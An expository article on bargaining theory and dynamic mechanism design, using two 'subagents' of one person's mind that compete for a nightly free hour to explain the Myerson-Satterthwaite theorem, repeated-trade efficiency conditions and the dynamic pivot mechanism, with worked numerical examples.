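# Repeated bargaining and dynamic mechanisms among long-lived subagents

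## Subagents, private information and the loss in a single bargain

Bargaining theory studies how parties with different interests reach agreements. Much of it concerns private information, where each party knows what a deal is worth to itself but can only guess what it is worth to the other. The theory of dynamic mechanisms extends this to parties that meet repeatedly while their circumstances change. Economists developed both theories for buyers, sellers and firms, but the mathematics applies to any parties with separate goals. Some writers describe a single mind as a collection of such parties. They call these parts of a larger agent *subagents* and model each as having its own preferences and information.

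Suppose a person has one free hour every evening, and one of their subagents cares about work while another cares about music. By habit the hour goes to work unless both agree to move it, so the work subagent is the holder and the music subagent is the claimant. The holder values the hour more the night before a deadline, and the claimant values it more when a piece is nearly ready to perform. Each knows its own value for that evening's hour but can't observe the other's.

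Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that an agent can prefer to keep whichever of two options it already has without ever wasting resources. He argued that no single utility function can describe such preferences, but a committee whose members must all consent to a change can. He proposed the committee as the better model of people because human choices often depend in this way on the path that led to them. According to a later argument, however, such subagents would make contracts with each other that led them to act on a single utility function.

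### Terms

Tonight's hour is worth c to the holder and v to the claimant. A party's *type* is whatever it privately knows that affects its payoff, so c is the holder's type and v is the claimant's. When v is larger than c, giving the hour to the claimant creates a gain of v − c. An arrangement is *efficient* if it yields the largest total payoff available, so a contested good always goes to whoever values it most.

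The holder will not give up the hour for nothing. A *transfer* is a payment, in something all parties value equally, that rewards or charges them for their reports. A mind may not contain any such thing, but suppose for now that the two subagents keep accounts in credits towards the weekend, and that a credit is worth the same to both. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the parties' reports into a decision and payments. For example, each subagent could name a number of credits, and if the claimant's number is higher, it gets the hour and pays the holder the average of the two.

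The weakness of that rule is that a claimant pays less if it names a lower number. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting its type truthfully. It is *individually rational* if each party does at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it refuses to take part, which is an hour worth c for the holder and nothing for the claimant. A mechanism is *budget balanced* if the payments among the parties sum to zero, so that the holder receives every credit the claimant pays and there is no outside subsidy.

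### The impossibility theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism for a single bargain of this sort can be efficient, incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced all at once. Their assumptions are mild. The two values are independent. Each is drawn from an interval with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap. Both parties care only about average payoffs, and a transfer is worth the same to each. Each decides whether to take part after learning its own value but before learning the other's.

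The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game and any equilibrium of it (a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other), one can build a mechanism that takes each party's reported value, works out the moves a party with that value would have made in equilibrium, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mechanism, it could also have gained by changing its moves in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Whatever any game can achieve in equilibrium, some mechanism with honest reports can therefore achieve too, so it is enough to rule out mechanisms of that kind.

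Payments that make honesty worthwhile show why they fail. If the claimant pays the holder's reported value whenever it gets the hour, its own report affects whether it gets the hour but not the price. It wants the hour exactly when v exceeds c, so it can do no better than tell the truth. By the same reasoning, the holder will be honest if it receives the claimant's reported value. On an evening with c = 0.4 and v = 0.7, the claimant pays 0.4 and the holder receives 0.7. Each gains 0.3, but the trade creates only 0.3 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.3.

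Apart from charging flat fees, no efficient mechanism can get honest reports with a smaller deficit. Compare a claimant of value v with one whose value is higher by a small amount Δ. The second could imitate the first, get the hour just as often for the same expected payment, and gain Δ more each time it succeeded. To keep it honest, the mechanism must leave it better off than the first by at least that much. So a claimant's expected payoff has to rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of getting the hour, and efficiency has already fixed that chance. Only the payoff of the claimant with the lowest value is still open. A flat entry fee would lower that payoff and cover some of the deficit, but this claimant has nothing to gain tonight and would stay out. The same holds for the holder with the highest value.

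Economists call these unavoidable payoffs informational rents. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, describes the theorem as a proof that under efficiency the two parties' rents together exceed the total gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also computed the shortfall. If G(t) is the probability that the holder's value is at most t, and F(t) the same for the claimant, the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is

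∫ G(t) (1 − F(t)) dt,

taken from the claimant's lowest possible value to the holder's highest. When the two ranges coincide, this equals the entire expected gain from efficient trade.

This result depends on its assumptions. If the claimant's lowest value lies above the holder's highest, any price in between works every time. The continuous spread of values also matters, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed with an example in which the holder's value is either 1 or 4 and the claimant's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. A price of 2 then produces trade only when trade is worthwhile. But if even a little probability is spread over the intervals between those values, no mechanism can be fully efficient. McAfee lists other exceptions from the earlier literature. Correlation between the two values can help, because a mechanism can then use one party's information to set the other's charges. It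 can also help if the good comes in variable quantities. An hour is divisible, but splitting it helps only if the first half hour is worth more than the second. If every minute has the same value, half an hour for certain is worth the same as a coin toss for the whole hour.

### Values uniform from 0 to 1

In the standard example, each subagent's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Four ways of settling one evening compare as follows.

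| Arrangement | The claimant gets the hour when | Chance of that | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with an outside subsidy | v > c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without subsidy | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v > 1/2 > c | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Holder names a take-it-or-leave-it price | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* derives the deficit in the first row from the slope argument. Under efficient trade, a claimant of value v gets the hour whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v. Its expected payoff must therefore rise at rate v from at least zero at v = 0, so it is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all claimants. A holder of value c gives up the hour with probability 1 − c and needs at least (1 − c)²/2 beyond its outside option, which also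 averages 1/6. Honest reporting therefore requires average payoffs totaling at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so the mechanism runs a deficit of at least 1/6 per evening.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must be given up. In this case the constraints of honesty, participation and a balanced budget reduce to one condition, which Myerson and Satterthwaite derived. On the evenings when the hour changes hands, v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average. Under efficient trade the average is only 1/3. Trades with a difference above 1/2 add slack to the condition and those below 1/2 use it up. The trades with the smallest gains use up the most slack and contribute the least, so they are the ones to give up. If the hour moves only when v exceeds c by at least t, the average difference is (1 + 2t)/3, which equals 1/2 when t = 1/4.

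The rule from the start, in which each side names a price and they split the difference, reaches this optimum. Because each subagent would be worse off if it were honest, the claimant names 2v/3 + 1/12 and the holder names 2c/3 + 1/4 (except at values where no trade is possible anyway). With v = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the offers are about 0.62 and 0.52, and the claimant gets the hour for about 0.57. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, they are about 0.48 and 0.52, so the holder keeps the hour, although transferring it would have been worth 0.2. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) reports that trade occurs on 9/32 of occasions, compared with 1/2 under full efficiency, and that the average gain is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6.

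Those totals assume that each side predicts the other's shading correctly. Crawford also analyzed the same game with less sophisticated players. If each side treats the other's offer as a random number, both shade too much, and trade takes place only 12.5% of the time. If each side instead assumes that its opponent reasons this way, both shade too little, and trade takes place about 35% of the time, which is above the equilibrium rate. The 84% is thus the maximum for parties with accurate beliefs, and parties with mistaken beliefs can end up above or below it.

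A fixed price is much simpler for both sides, since each only has to accept when the price suits it and has no reason to think about the other. At a price of 1/2, the hour moves when the claimant values it above 1/2 and the holder below, which happens on a quarter of all evenings, with an average gain of 1/2 on each. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 result of Hagerty and Rogerson that fixed prices, and lotteries over them, are the only voluntary and budget-balanced mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the other party does. In the uniform case, securing that property means achieving 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%.

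The last row of the table shows the effect of one-sided bargaining power. A holder that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer asks for (1 + c)/2, which is always above its own value c, and so gives up some trades to get a better price on the rest. A claimant with the same power would offer v/2, and by symmetry the total gain is again 1/8.

The theorem depends on the assumption, made so far, that the holder owns the whole hour by default. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, studied parties that each own a share of the contested thing. They found that when the parties' ranges of possible values overlap, efficiency is typically possible for a wide band of ownership shares if the two sides have equal bargaining power, but is never possible when one side owns everything. A party that owns half does not know whether it will buy the other half or sell its own, so if it understates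 its value to buy at a low price, it may end up selling at one. These opposing incentives reduce the payoff needed to induce honest reports. For uniform values and half an hour each by default, honest reports and voluntary participation require a total expected payoff of 7/12, while efficient use of the hour yields 8/12, leaving a surplus of 1/12. The same calculation shows that efficiency is possible for any default share between about 21% and 79%. A mind whose habits divide the hour more evenly would therefore find an efficient bargain easier to reach.

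### How far the percentages travel

The 84% and 75% figures apply to uniform distributions, and the loss can be worse for others. Liu and colleagues proved this year that the best unsubsidised mechanism secures at least half of the full gains from trade, whatever the two distributions, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the best possible guarantee was between 32% and 74%.

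Fixed prices have no such floor. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the guarantee shrinks as the potential gains fall relative to the value of what the holder already has. The best price secures at least 54% of the gains when they equal that value, 36% when they are a tenth of it, and 26% when they are a hundredth. In the hard cases, the hour is nearly always worth an ordinary amount to the claimant and very rarely worth an enormous amount, while the holder's value varies over the ordinary range. Many holders then refuse a low price, even when the claimant values the hour enormously, and a high price rules out trade with every ordinary claimant.

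A fixed price can still capture much of the available value. Lin and colleagues show that the best fixed price always achieves at least 73.8% of the maximum total welfare, which includes the value of leaving the hour with its current holder. McAfee found that when the claimant's median value is above the holder's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the gains from trade. McAfee also found that proportional losses tend to be largest where the potential gains are small.

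### The same two parties, every evening

Subagents bargaining over a single hour cannot avoid the loss by bargaining for longer. As McAfee notes, Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1993 that drawn-out bargaining over one item can end in efficient trade, but the delay itself is a loss, and the parties do no better overall than the one-shot limit allows. This result does not cover subagents who have a new hour to allocate every evening.

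The first difference is that future payoffs can reward honesty today. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's; a patient party has δ near 1. A party's *continuation value* is what it expects to gain from the rest of the relationship. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two subagents expect to allocate every later hour efficiently and share the gains equally, 1/12 each per evening. Each then has a continuation value of 0.75, while the gain from tonight's hour is at most 1 and averages 1/6. A subagent that lies to get a slightly better price tonight therefore puts a comparatively large future gain at risk.

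A lasting relationship also changes who would accept an entry fee. In the one-off bargain, a claimant with no use for tonight's hour refused to pay anything, so the deficit remained. In a lasting relationship, the same claimant expects to gain from later evenings, so it can pay a fee tonight and still come out ahead. The fees can then help fund the payments that induce honest reports. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, identify this future surplus as the reason repeated trade can be fully efficient where a single trade cannot, provided the parties are patient enough and their values change enough over time.

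Repeated bargaining can overcome the one-shot theorem only if the parties' types change over time. *Persistence* is how strongly a party's type today predicts its type later, ranging from types drawn afresh each period to types that never change. In one of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, a value stays the same with a fixed probability and is otherwise redrawn from the same distribution. If that probability is zero, a claimant with no use for the hour tonight has the same prospects for tomorrow as any other. If it is one, that claimant will never have a use for the hour, so there is no future gain for the fee to draw on. The one-shot theorem then applies in full, however patient the parties are.

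Repetition also leaves a record. Nobody can check a single claim that the hour is worth 0.95, but if values are uniform and drawn afresh each day, an honest claimant should report more than 0.9 on about ten evenings in a hundred, and one that does so on sixty is plainly exaggerating. When types persist, however, whatever a subagent reveals tonight can be used against it later. A music subagent that once admits to valuing the hour at 0.9 may face a price close to 0.9 from then on. It may do better by *pooling*, which means behaving the same way whatever its type, so that its behaviour reveals nothing. But if it makes the same modest offer every evening, whether it values the hour at 0.3 or 0.9, the hour no longer reliably goes to whichever subagent values it more.

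## When repeated trade can be fully efficient

Suppose the work and music subagents settle who gets a new hour every evening, indefinitely, and each still observes only its own value. Skrzypacz and Toikka found the exact condition under which some mechanism can be fully efficient, giving every hour to whichever subagent values it more, with no subsidy and with both free to refuse at the start. Once a subagent knows its own value on the first evening, it can forecast the total gains from the whole relationship, and the forecast depends on that value. Full efficiency is possible if and only if the lowest forecast the claimant could hold and the lowest the holder could hold add up to at least the average total gains.

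### The inequality

Let vₜ and cₜ be the claimant's and the holder's values on evening t, counting from 0. Under efficient trade, the gain on that evening is vₜ − cₜ if this is positive and zero otherwise, which economists write as (vₜ − cₜ)⁺. The discounted gains from the relationship are

Y = (1 − δ) × [(v₀ − c₀)⁺ + δ(v₁ − c₁)⁺ + δ²(v₂ − c₂)⁺ + …].

The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into an average per evening. Write E[Y] for the expected value of Y before either subagent knows anything, E[Y | v₀] for the claimant's expectation once it knows its first value, and E[Y | c₀] for the holder's. The condition is

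min E[Y | v₀] + min E[Y | c₀] ≥ E[Y],

where the first minimum runs over every value the claimant might start with and the second over every value the holder might start with.

The result assumes that the two parties' values evolve independently and that each party's value tomorrow depends on the past only through its value today. A further technical condition is that a small change in a party's starting type has only a gradual effect on what that party can expect later.

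### Paying for honesty with entry fees

The proof starts with a Groves scheme, the payments that made honesty worthwhile in a single bargain. The claimant pays the holder's reported value, and the holder receives the claimant's. If the two subagents repeat this every evening, each earns the whole gain v − c each time, so neither wants to lie or to leave. A report affects only that evening's hour and payments, so repetition creates no new opportunities for lying. The payments run a deficit of v − c on every evening with a trade, which averages E[Y].

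The scheme can also charge each subagent a one-time fee on the first evening. The fee can't depend on what the subagent reports, because that would give it a reason to lie. The fee must therefore be low enough for every type to accept, including the type that expects the least from the scheme. A claimant that starts at v₀ expects E[Y | v₀], so the largest fee that every claimant type will accept is the minimum of E[Y | v₀] over v₀. The same reasoning applies to the holder. The two fees cover the deficit if and only if the inequality holds.

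This shows that the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because no other efficient scheme with honest reports can raise more money. As in the single bargain, efficiency and honesty together fix how fast a party's payoff must rise with its type, except that the payoff now covers the whole relationship and the type is the party's starting type. Every efficient mechanism with honest reports therefore gives each party the same payoffs as the Groves scheme, apart from a constant that acts as an entry fee. When the inequality fails, the smallest subsidy that restores efficiency is the gap between its two sides, E[Y] − min E[Y | v₀] − min E[Y | c₀].

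For a single evening with equal ranges, both minimums are zero and the formula gives the one-shot subsidy again.

### Values drawn afresh each evening

Suppose each value is a new draw every evening and both subagents have the same range of possible values. The gloomiest claimant has no use for tonight's hour, but from tomorrow its prospects are as good as anyone's. It forecasts δE[Y]. So does a holder at the top of its range, who will certainly keep the hour tonight. The inequality becomes 2δE[Y] ≥ E[Y], or

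δ ≥ 1/2.

Skrzypacz and Toikka note that Athey and Miller had reached the same cutoff by another route in 2007.

With uniform values and δ = 0.9, the average gain is 1/6 per evening, and the whole relationship is worth 1.67 credits in tonight's terms, which is also the expected deficit of the Groves scheme. Each subagent would pay up to 1.5 credits to enter, so entry fees could raise 3 credits, enough to cover the deficit and leave 1.33 to hand back. With δ = 0.4, the relationship's value and the expected deficit are both only 0.28 credits, but neither subagent would pay more than 0.11 to enter, so the fees leave a fifth of the deficit uncovered.

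A mind with more than two parts needs more patience to trade efficiently. Skrzypacz and Toikka extend the inequality to n parties by requiring the parties' lowest forecasts to add up to at least (n − 1)E[Y]. The Groves scheme pays each of the n parties the whole gain, which covers only one of those payments, so the deficit is n − 1 times the gain. In a committee, for example, a change might not be worth making on any evening when at least one member has their worst type. If types are drawn afresh every evening, each member's lowest forecast is again δE[Y], and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. A committee of two therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, and a committee of ten needs at least 0.9.

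### Values that persist

A deadline or a half-learned piece of music usually lasts longer than one evening. In the earlier example, a value either stays the same overnight, with a probability now written γ, or *renews*, meaning it is redrawn. Both subagents have the same range of values and the same γ.

Take a claimant that starts at the bottom of the range. By evening t, its value has never renewed with probability γᵗ, and in that case it still has no use for the hour. Otherwise its value has renewed at least once and the expected gain is the ordinary average, g. Its forecast is therefore

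E[Y | lowest v₀] = (1 − δ) Σ δᵗ(1 − γᵗ)g = g × δ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ).

The gloomiest holder has the same forecast, and E[Y] is simply g. The inequality requires twice the fraction on the right to be at least 1, so 2δ(1 − γ) ≥ 1 − δγ. Collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ).

With γ = 0, the cutoff is again 1/2. With γ = 0.9, a value lasts ten evenings on average and the cutoff rises to about 0.91. Two subagents with δ = 0.9 fall just below it. Each would pay an entry fee of up to 47.4% of the expected gains, so together the fees cover at most 94.7% of the deficit. With δ = 0.95, each would pay up to 65.5%, which is more than enough to cover the deficit.

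The two subagents' values need not renew with equal probability. In general, the geometric mean of their renewal probabilities must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. If the holder's value renews with probability 0.1 each evening but the claimant's renews every evening, a discount factor of about 0.76 is enough. Frequent renewal on one side can therefore compensate for infrequent renewal on the other, but not if one party's value never renews, because the geometric mean is then zero and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. If neither value ever renews, the one-shot impossibility result applies again, and the parties can do no better than repeat the best single-bargain mechanism every evening.

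Skrzypacz and Toikka proved more generally that persistence makes efficiency harder to reach, provided that a higher value today makes higher values tomorrow more likely. Their counterexample shows why this condition is needed. Suppose there are two evenings, no discounting and uniform starting values, and a subagent with value v tonight will have value 1 − v tomorrow. Tonight's value predicts tomorrow's perfectly, but a claimant with no use for the hour tonight will want it badly tomorrow, so it still expects a good gain overall. The claimant with the lowest expected gain has value 1/2 on both evenings, and it expects an average of 1/8 per evening. The two parties' lowest expected gains add up to 1/4, well above the required 1/6. Efficiency was harder to reach in the earlier example because a party could be stuck for a long time with little to gain.

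### Meeting more often

Two parties can't make up for impatience just by dealing with each other more often. If they meet every minute instead of every evening, they discount very little between meetings, so δ per meeting is close to 1. But their values also have less time to change, so γ is closer to 1 as well.

Let r be the rate at which the parties discount the future and λ the rate at which their values renew, both per day. For a short interval of Δ days, the probability of a renewal is about λΔ and (1 − δ)/δ is about rΔ. The condition λΔ ≥ rΔ then has Δ on both sides, and what remains in the limit of continuous trading is

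λ ≥ r.

Values must renew at least as fast as the parties discount the future. If the two renewal rates differ, λ is their geometric mean.

Suppose r is 0.1 a day and λ is 0.05 a day, so that a value lasts twenty days on average. If the subagents meet once a day, the entry fees fall about 37% short of the deficit. Meeting more often reduces the shortfall a little, but even continuous trading leaves a third of the deficit uncovered. If r fell to 0.04, the fees would cover the deficit with one meeting a day. Skrzypacz and Toikka conclude that theorems that guarantee efficiency "for δ close to 1" should be read as claims about parties that care about the distant future, and need not hold for parties that merely interact often. For example, dividing an evening hour into sixty decisions does little for two subagents whose values don't change during that hour.

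### Knowing one's own long-run average

In these examples, each subagent knows the statistical rule behind the other's values and lacks only the other's current value. But a music subagent might also know whether it is generally keen on the hour or generally lukewarm, while the work subagent can only guess.

Skrzypacz and Toikka worked out a case in which each party's value is drawn anew between 0 and 1 every evening, and each party privately knows whether its own distribution tilts towards high or low values. With the widest range of tilts they allow, a party's long-run average can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Because the tilts are symmetric, each value still looks uniform to someone who doesn't know the tilt, and the average gain is still 1/6.

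If a party's average can lie up to w above or below 1/2, the gloomiest claimant starts with a value of 0 and an average of 1/2 − w. On each later evening it expects a gain of 1/6 − w/2, and the gloomiest holder expects the same. The condition works out at

δ ≥ 1/(2 − 6w).

When w is zero, both averages are common knowledge and the cutoff for the discount factor is 1/2. The cutoff rises to 2/3 when the averages lie between 5/12 and 7/12, and to 1 when they range from 1/3 to 2/3. No discount factor below 1 is then high enough, so full efficiency needs a subsidy however patient the parties are, even if their values change completely every evening.

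Patience helps in the other cases because tonight's value matters less in a longer relationship, but a long-run average matters as much on the thousandth evening as on the first. A claimant that knows it is lukewarm will never get the gains that others expect, so the entry fee has to be low enough for it to accept. As long as the distribution stays symmetric, the condition depends only on the range of possible averages, so a remote chance of a very lukewarm partner is as damaging as a substantial one.

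Something similar happens if a party privately knows how persistent its own values are. In one example, Skrzypacz and Toikka found that efficiency is possible only if it would also be possible with both parties known to have the most persistent values in the range. If the parties' ranges are equal, efficiency is impossible whenever one party might be permanently stuck at its worst value.

### Falling slightly short of efficiency

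The inequality tests for full efficiency, so a relationship can fail it badly and still lose very little. Suppose values follow a normal distribution and drift back towards a long-run mean after each disturbance. Values then have no lower limit, so a claimant might start so far below its mean that recovery would take longer than any given period, and its forecast can be arbitrarily close to zero. The same holds for the holder, so the subsidy needed for full efficiency equals the entire expected gains, at any level of patience.

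But such extreme starting values are very rare, and hardly any of the gains depend on them. Skrzypacz and Toikka considered a mechanism that ends trade for good if either party's first report is extreme and trades efficiently otherwise. This gives up a small part of the gains but greatly reduces the payments needed to keep the parties honest. As the parties become more patient, the mechanism can exclude fewer types, and the total gains approach the maximum. If the parties instead keep the same discount rate and meet more often, a gap remains.

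When an inefficient mechanism is the best available, its losses depend on what the parties knew at the start. For normally distributed values, the best mechanism transfers the hour only if v exceeds c by some margin. If each party's initial secret is its first value, the margin shrinks to zero over time, because the first value predicts later ones less and less well. If the initial secret is the long-run mean, and the first values are common knowledge, trade on the first evening is efficient. With persistent values, the margin then grows from evening to evening, as values come to depend more on the mean and less on where they started.

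### Guarantees that cannot be combined

Skrzypacz and Toikka show that when the inequality holds, the parties can trade efficiently under either of two arrangements. In the first, their payments sum to zero every evening, but they choose whether to take part only once, at the start, so an enforceable contract must keep them from leaving later. In the second, they remain free to leave on any evening, but the budget balances only in expectation over the whole relationship, so someone outside it must cover any shortfall.

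If the subagents know which evening is their last, no efficient mechanism with honest reports can both leave them free to quit and balance the budget every evening. The budget has already balanced on each earlier evening, so no money is left to subsidise the last one, and there are no later gains to make a fee worth paying. The last evening is therefore an ordinary single bargain, which can't be efficient when the subagents' possible values overlap. This problem doesn't arise if the relationship may end after any evening with a fixed probability, because there is always a chance of another evening, and that chance becomes part of the discount factor.

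Even without a last evening, the original inequality is not enough to combine the two guarantees. The most pessimistic forecasts must cover the expected gains on the first evening and on every later evening, whatever the two values were the evening before. In the uniform example with γ = 0.9, the hardest case comes after an evening on which the claimant valued the hour at 1 and the holder valued it at 0. Both values will probably persist, so the next evening's expected gains and the Groves scheme's deficit are both large. But either value might renew overnight at its worst level, and the fees must be acceptable to a party in that position. This raises the required discount factor from about 0.91 to about 0.97, so two subagents with δ = 0.95 satisfy the original inequality but not the stronger condition.

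*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) fully treats this stricter problem for parties with finitely many possible types. Instead of the single entry fee, Lamba's mechanism charges a smaller fee each evening, based on the parties' reports from the evening before, and then applies a version of the Groves payments. He shows that some mechanism can meet all the requirements every evening if and only if this one covers its costs in expectation after every history.

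With fresh uniform draws and δ = 0.9, the single entry fee could be as high as 1.5 credits, while an evening fee could be at most 0.15. A claimant with no use for tonight's hour will still pay 0.15, because staying out means losing a place in the relationship worth exactly that much. At that maximum, the two claimants' evening fees raise 0.30 credits in total, which more than covers the average deficit of 0.17.

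Lamba also proved that, with a finite number of types, full efficiency is possible at any degree of persistence short of complete if the parties are patient enough. But he proved that if the single bargain is inefficient, then for any fixed level of patience, some degree of persistence makes full efficiency impossible. In his two-type example, too, the smallest surplus follows an evening with the highest value and the lowest cost, the types that gain most from trade.

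In the same paper, Lamba also asks whether an intermediary, a third party that collects the fees and makes the payments, can achieve anything the two parties can't. It is a strong assumption that an intermediary will honour its commitments whatever happens, so he requires its expected future receipts to cover its expected future payments after every history, which means it never has a reason to walk away. He found that in the basic model, whenever such an intermediary can make an arrangement work, the parties can do so by themselves, with payments between them that sum to zero every evening.

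This changes if information can leak. Suppose the music subagent might learn the work subagent's value for tonight before making its own report. To be safe, a mechanism must then make honesty the best choice even for a party that knows the other's type. An intermediary can do this whenever it can achieve efficiency at all, but the parties cannot do it with payments that balance every evening. An intermediary also helps if each party sees only its own payment and whether a trade took place. Lamba found that when the parties can observe payments and those payments must balance every evening, they do better if they see each other's reports at the end of each evening. This is unusual in mechanism design, where giving the parties less information usually makes honesty easier to secure.

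An intermediary can do more for parties that meet only once. *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (Ma, Song and Tong, 2026) studies a platform that serves a new buyer and a new seller in every round. The platform does not observe their values and learns only whether they traded. It may subsidise a trade out of its earlier profits and the interest on them. The paper measures how much the platform loses while it learns, relative to the best fixed price, which is a much weaker target than full efficiency. Over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable loss grows like T to the power 3/4 without interest and like T to the power 5/7 if the interest rate is high enough. The platform cannot charge one-time traders a fee against future gains, so any subsidy has to come from its savings.

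### Joining late

A claimant with no use for tonight's hour pays the entry fee of 1.5 credits only because it would otherwise lose every later hour too. *Ready to trade?* (Garrett, 2016) examines what happens without that threat. In its model, each party becomes able to join an agreement at a random time that only it knows. Before then, it may not have heard of the offer, or may not have had the attention to spare to work out what a long agreement involves. Since efficiency requires trade from the moment both parties are ready, the mechanism must admit a party whenever it turns up. A party that was ready all along can then pretend to have only just become ready.

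Suppose the joining fee is F credits on any evening, with uniform fresh draws, δ = 0.9 and the holder already present. A claimant with no use for tonight's hour can join now and expect 1.5 − F. If it waits until tomorrow, it loses nothing tonight and pays the fee a day later, so it expects 1.5 − 0.9F in tonight's terms. Waiting is better for any positive fee. A fee that grew by a ninth every evening would remove the advantage of waiting, but it would soon be more than any newcomer was willing to pay. The mechanism therefore can't charge the claimant anything for its future gains.

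Garrett proved that if both parties have private arrival times of this kind, and their possible values overlap every evening, then efficient trade always runs a deficit. The smallest possible deficit is the same as in a series of separate single bargains. A subsidy is needed however patient the parties are and however quickly their values change. In the example with equal ranges, the subsidy is again the entire expected gain.

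If the holder is known to be present from the start and only the claimant's arrival is private, the mechanism needs a much smaller subsidy. It can still charge the holder for future participation, because a holder that refuses on the first evening is permanently excluded. With fresh draws and equal ranges, the shortfall is one evening's expected gain multiplied by the probability that the claimant is ready on the first evening. This amount is positive at every discount factor below 1. However, if the claimant's highest possible value is above the holder's highest, or its lowest is above the holder's lowest, sufficiently patient parties need no subsidy.

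The same problem can arise when everyone knows that both parties are there from the beginning. The cutoff of δ ≥ 1/2 assumes that a party that refuses on the first evening stays excluded forever. But on the second evening both parties would gain from letting it back in. Garrett points out that they might well renegotiate, or that an authority that aims for efficiency would come under pressure to readmit it. If both parties expect this, the threat of exclusion won't deter them from refusing. With fresh draws and equal ranges, efficiency without a subsidy is then impossible however patient they are. So δ ≥ 1/2 is enough for the work and music subagents only if one of them could really be shut out of every later evening after refusing to pay once.

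The practical loss may still be small. Garrett also worked out the best arrangement that runs no expected deficit when values are fresh draws and arrival times are private. Under standard conditions on the distributions, it blocks some worthwhile trades on the first evening that both parties are present and trades efficiently every evening after that. The more patient the parties are, the smaller the share of the total gains they can lose on that first evening.

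## The dynamic pivot mechanism

Skrzypacz and Toikka used entry fees to cover a deficit that arose because the holder already owned the hour. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) studied parties that compete for something none of them owns, such as time on a shared machine. Their payment rule needs neither entry fees nor a subsidy. In every period, each party pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. The decision is then always efficient, each party does best by reporting its type truthfully, and no party ever gains by leaving.

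In the running example, suppose for now that the evening hour belongs to nobody by default. A subagent that refuses to take part gets no hours, and the others continue without it.

### What a party adds

The model allows any number of parties. Each party's type follows its own independent Markov process, so, as before, tomorrow's type depends on the past only through today's. Everyone knows the transition probabilities, which are the odds of each change in type. In Skrzypacz and Toikka's model, these odds didn't depend on who got the hour, but here tonight's decision can change them. For example, finishing a task makes another hour on it worthless, and an hour's practice may show the music subagent that a piece isn't worth learning.

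A party can also start or end in an inactive state, in which it values every outcome at zero, so the model covers parties that arrive and leave at times only they know. Since the pivot mechanism charges no entry fee, Garrett's late joiners would gain nothing by pretending to have just arrived.

Let W be the expected discounted value, from tonight onwards, of the best joint plan for all the parties, given their current types. Let W₋ᵢ be the value of the best plan for everyone except party i. Party i's *marginal contribution* is Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ.

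The mechanism leaves each party with exactly its marginal contribution, counted from any evening onwards. If party i expects Mᵢ from tonight on and will again expect its marginal contribution from tomorrow on, then tonight alone must give it the difference,

mᵢ = Mᵢ(tonight) − δE[Mᵢ(tomorrow)].

So party i pays its value from tonight's decision minus mᵢ. To see what this amounts to, let a be tonight's decision under the joint plan and b the decision under the best plan without party i. Write u₋ᵢ for the total value of a decision to the other parties tonight. The payment is then

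pᵢ = [u₋ᵢ(b) − u₋ᵢ(a)] + δ[W₋ᵢ(tomorrow after b) − W₋ᵢ(tomorrow after a)].

The first bracket is what the others give up tonight because the plan also serves party i. The second is how much worse off tonight's decision leaves them tomorrow if party i then disappears. Tonight's payment excludes party i's influence on later decisions, because the mechanism charges for that on the evenings they are made. The second bracket can be negative, since the others may start tomorrow with more still to gain, but the total payment can't be, because b is the best start for the others.

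If tonight's decision doesn't affect anyone's later type, the second bracket is zero. The mechanism is then an ordinary auction repeated every evening, in which the winner pays the losers' highest value.

### Three tasks in a queue

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the mechanism with tasks that compete for one facility. Suppose three subagents each have one task that fills an hour of the evening, and finishing the tasks is worth 10, 6 and 3. These values don't change while the tasks wait, so delay lowers the total only through discounting. With δ = 0.9, the best plan does the tasks in descending order of value and is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 3 = 17.83.

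Without the first subagent, the other two would each move up an evening, and their plan would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.70. The first subagent therefore contributes 9.13 and pays 10 − 9.13 = 0.87. The formula gives the same payment. The others lose 6 tonight because the second task would otherwise have had the hour, but they start tomorrow with tasks worth 8.70 instead of 3, which reduces the charge by 0.9 × 5.70 = 5.13, to 0.87.

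| Task | Evening | Delay it imposes on others | Payment that evening | Left for its subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First | 0.60 on the second task, 0.27 on the third | 0.87 | 9.13 |
| 6 | Second | 0.30 on the third task | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| 3 | Third | None | 0 | 3.00 |

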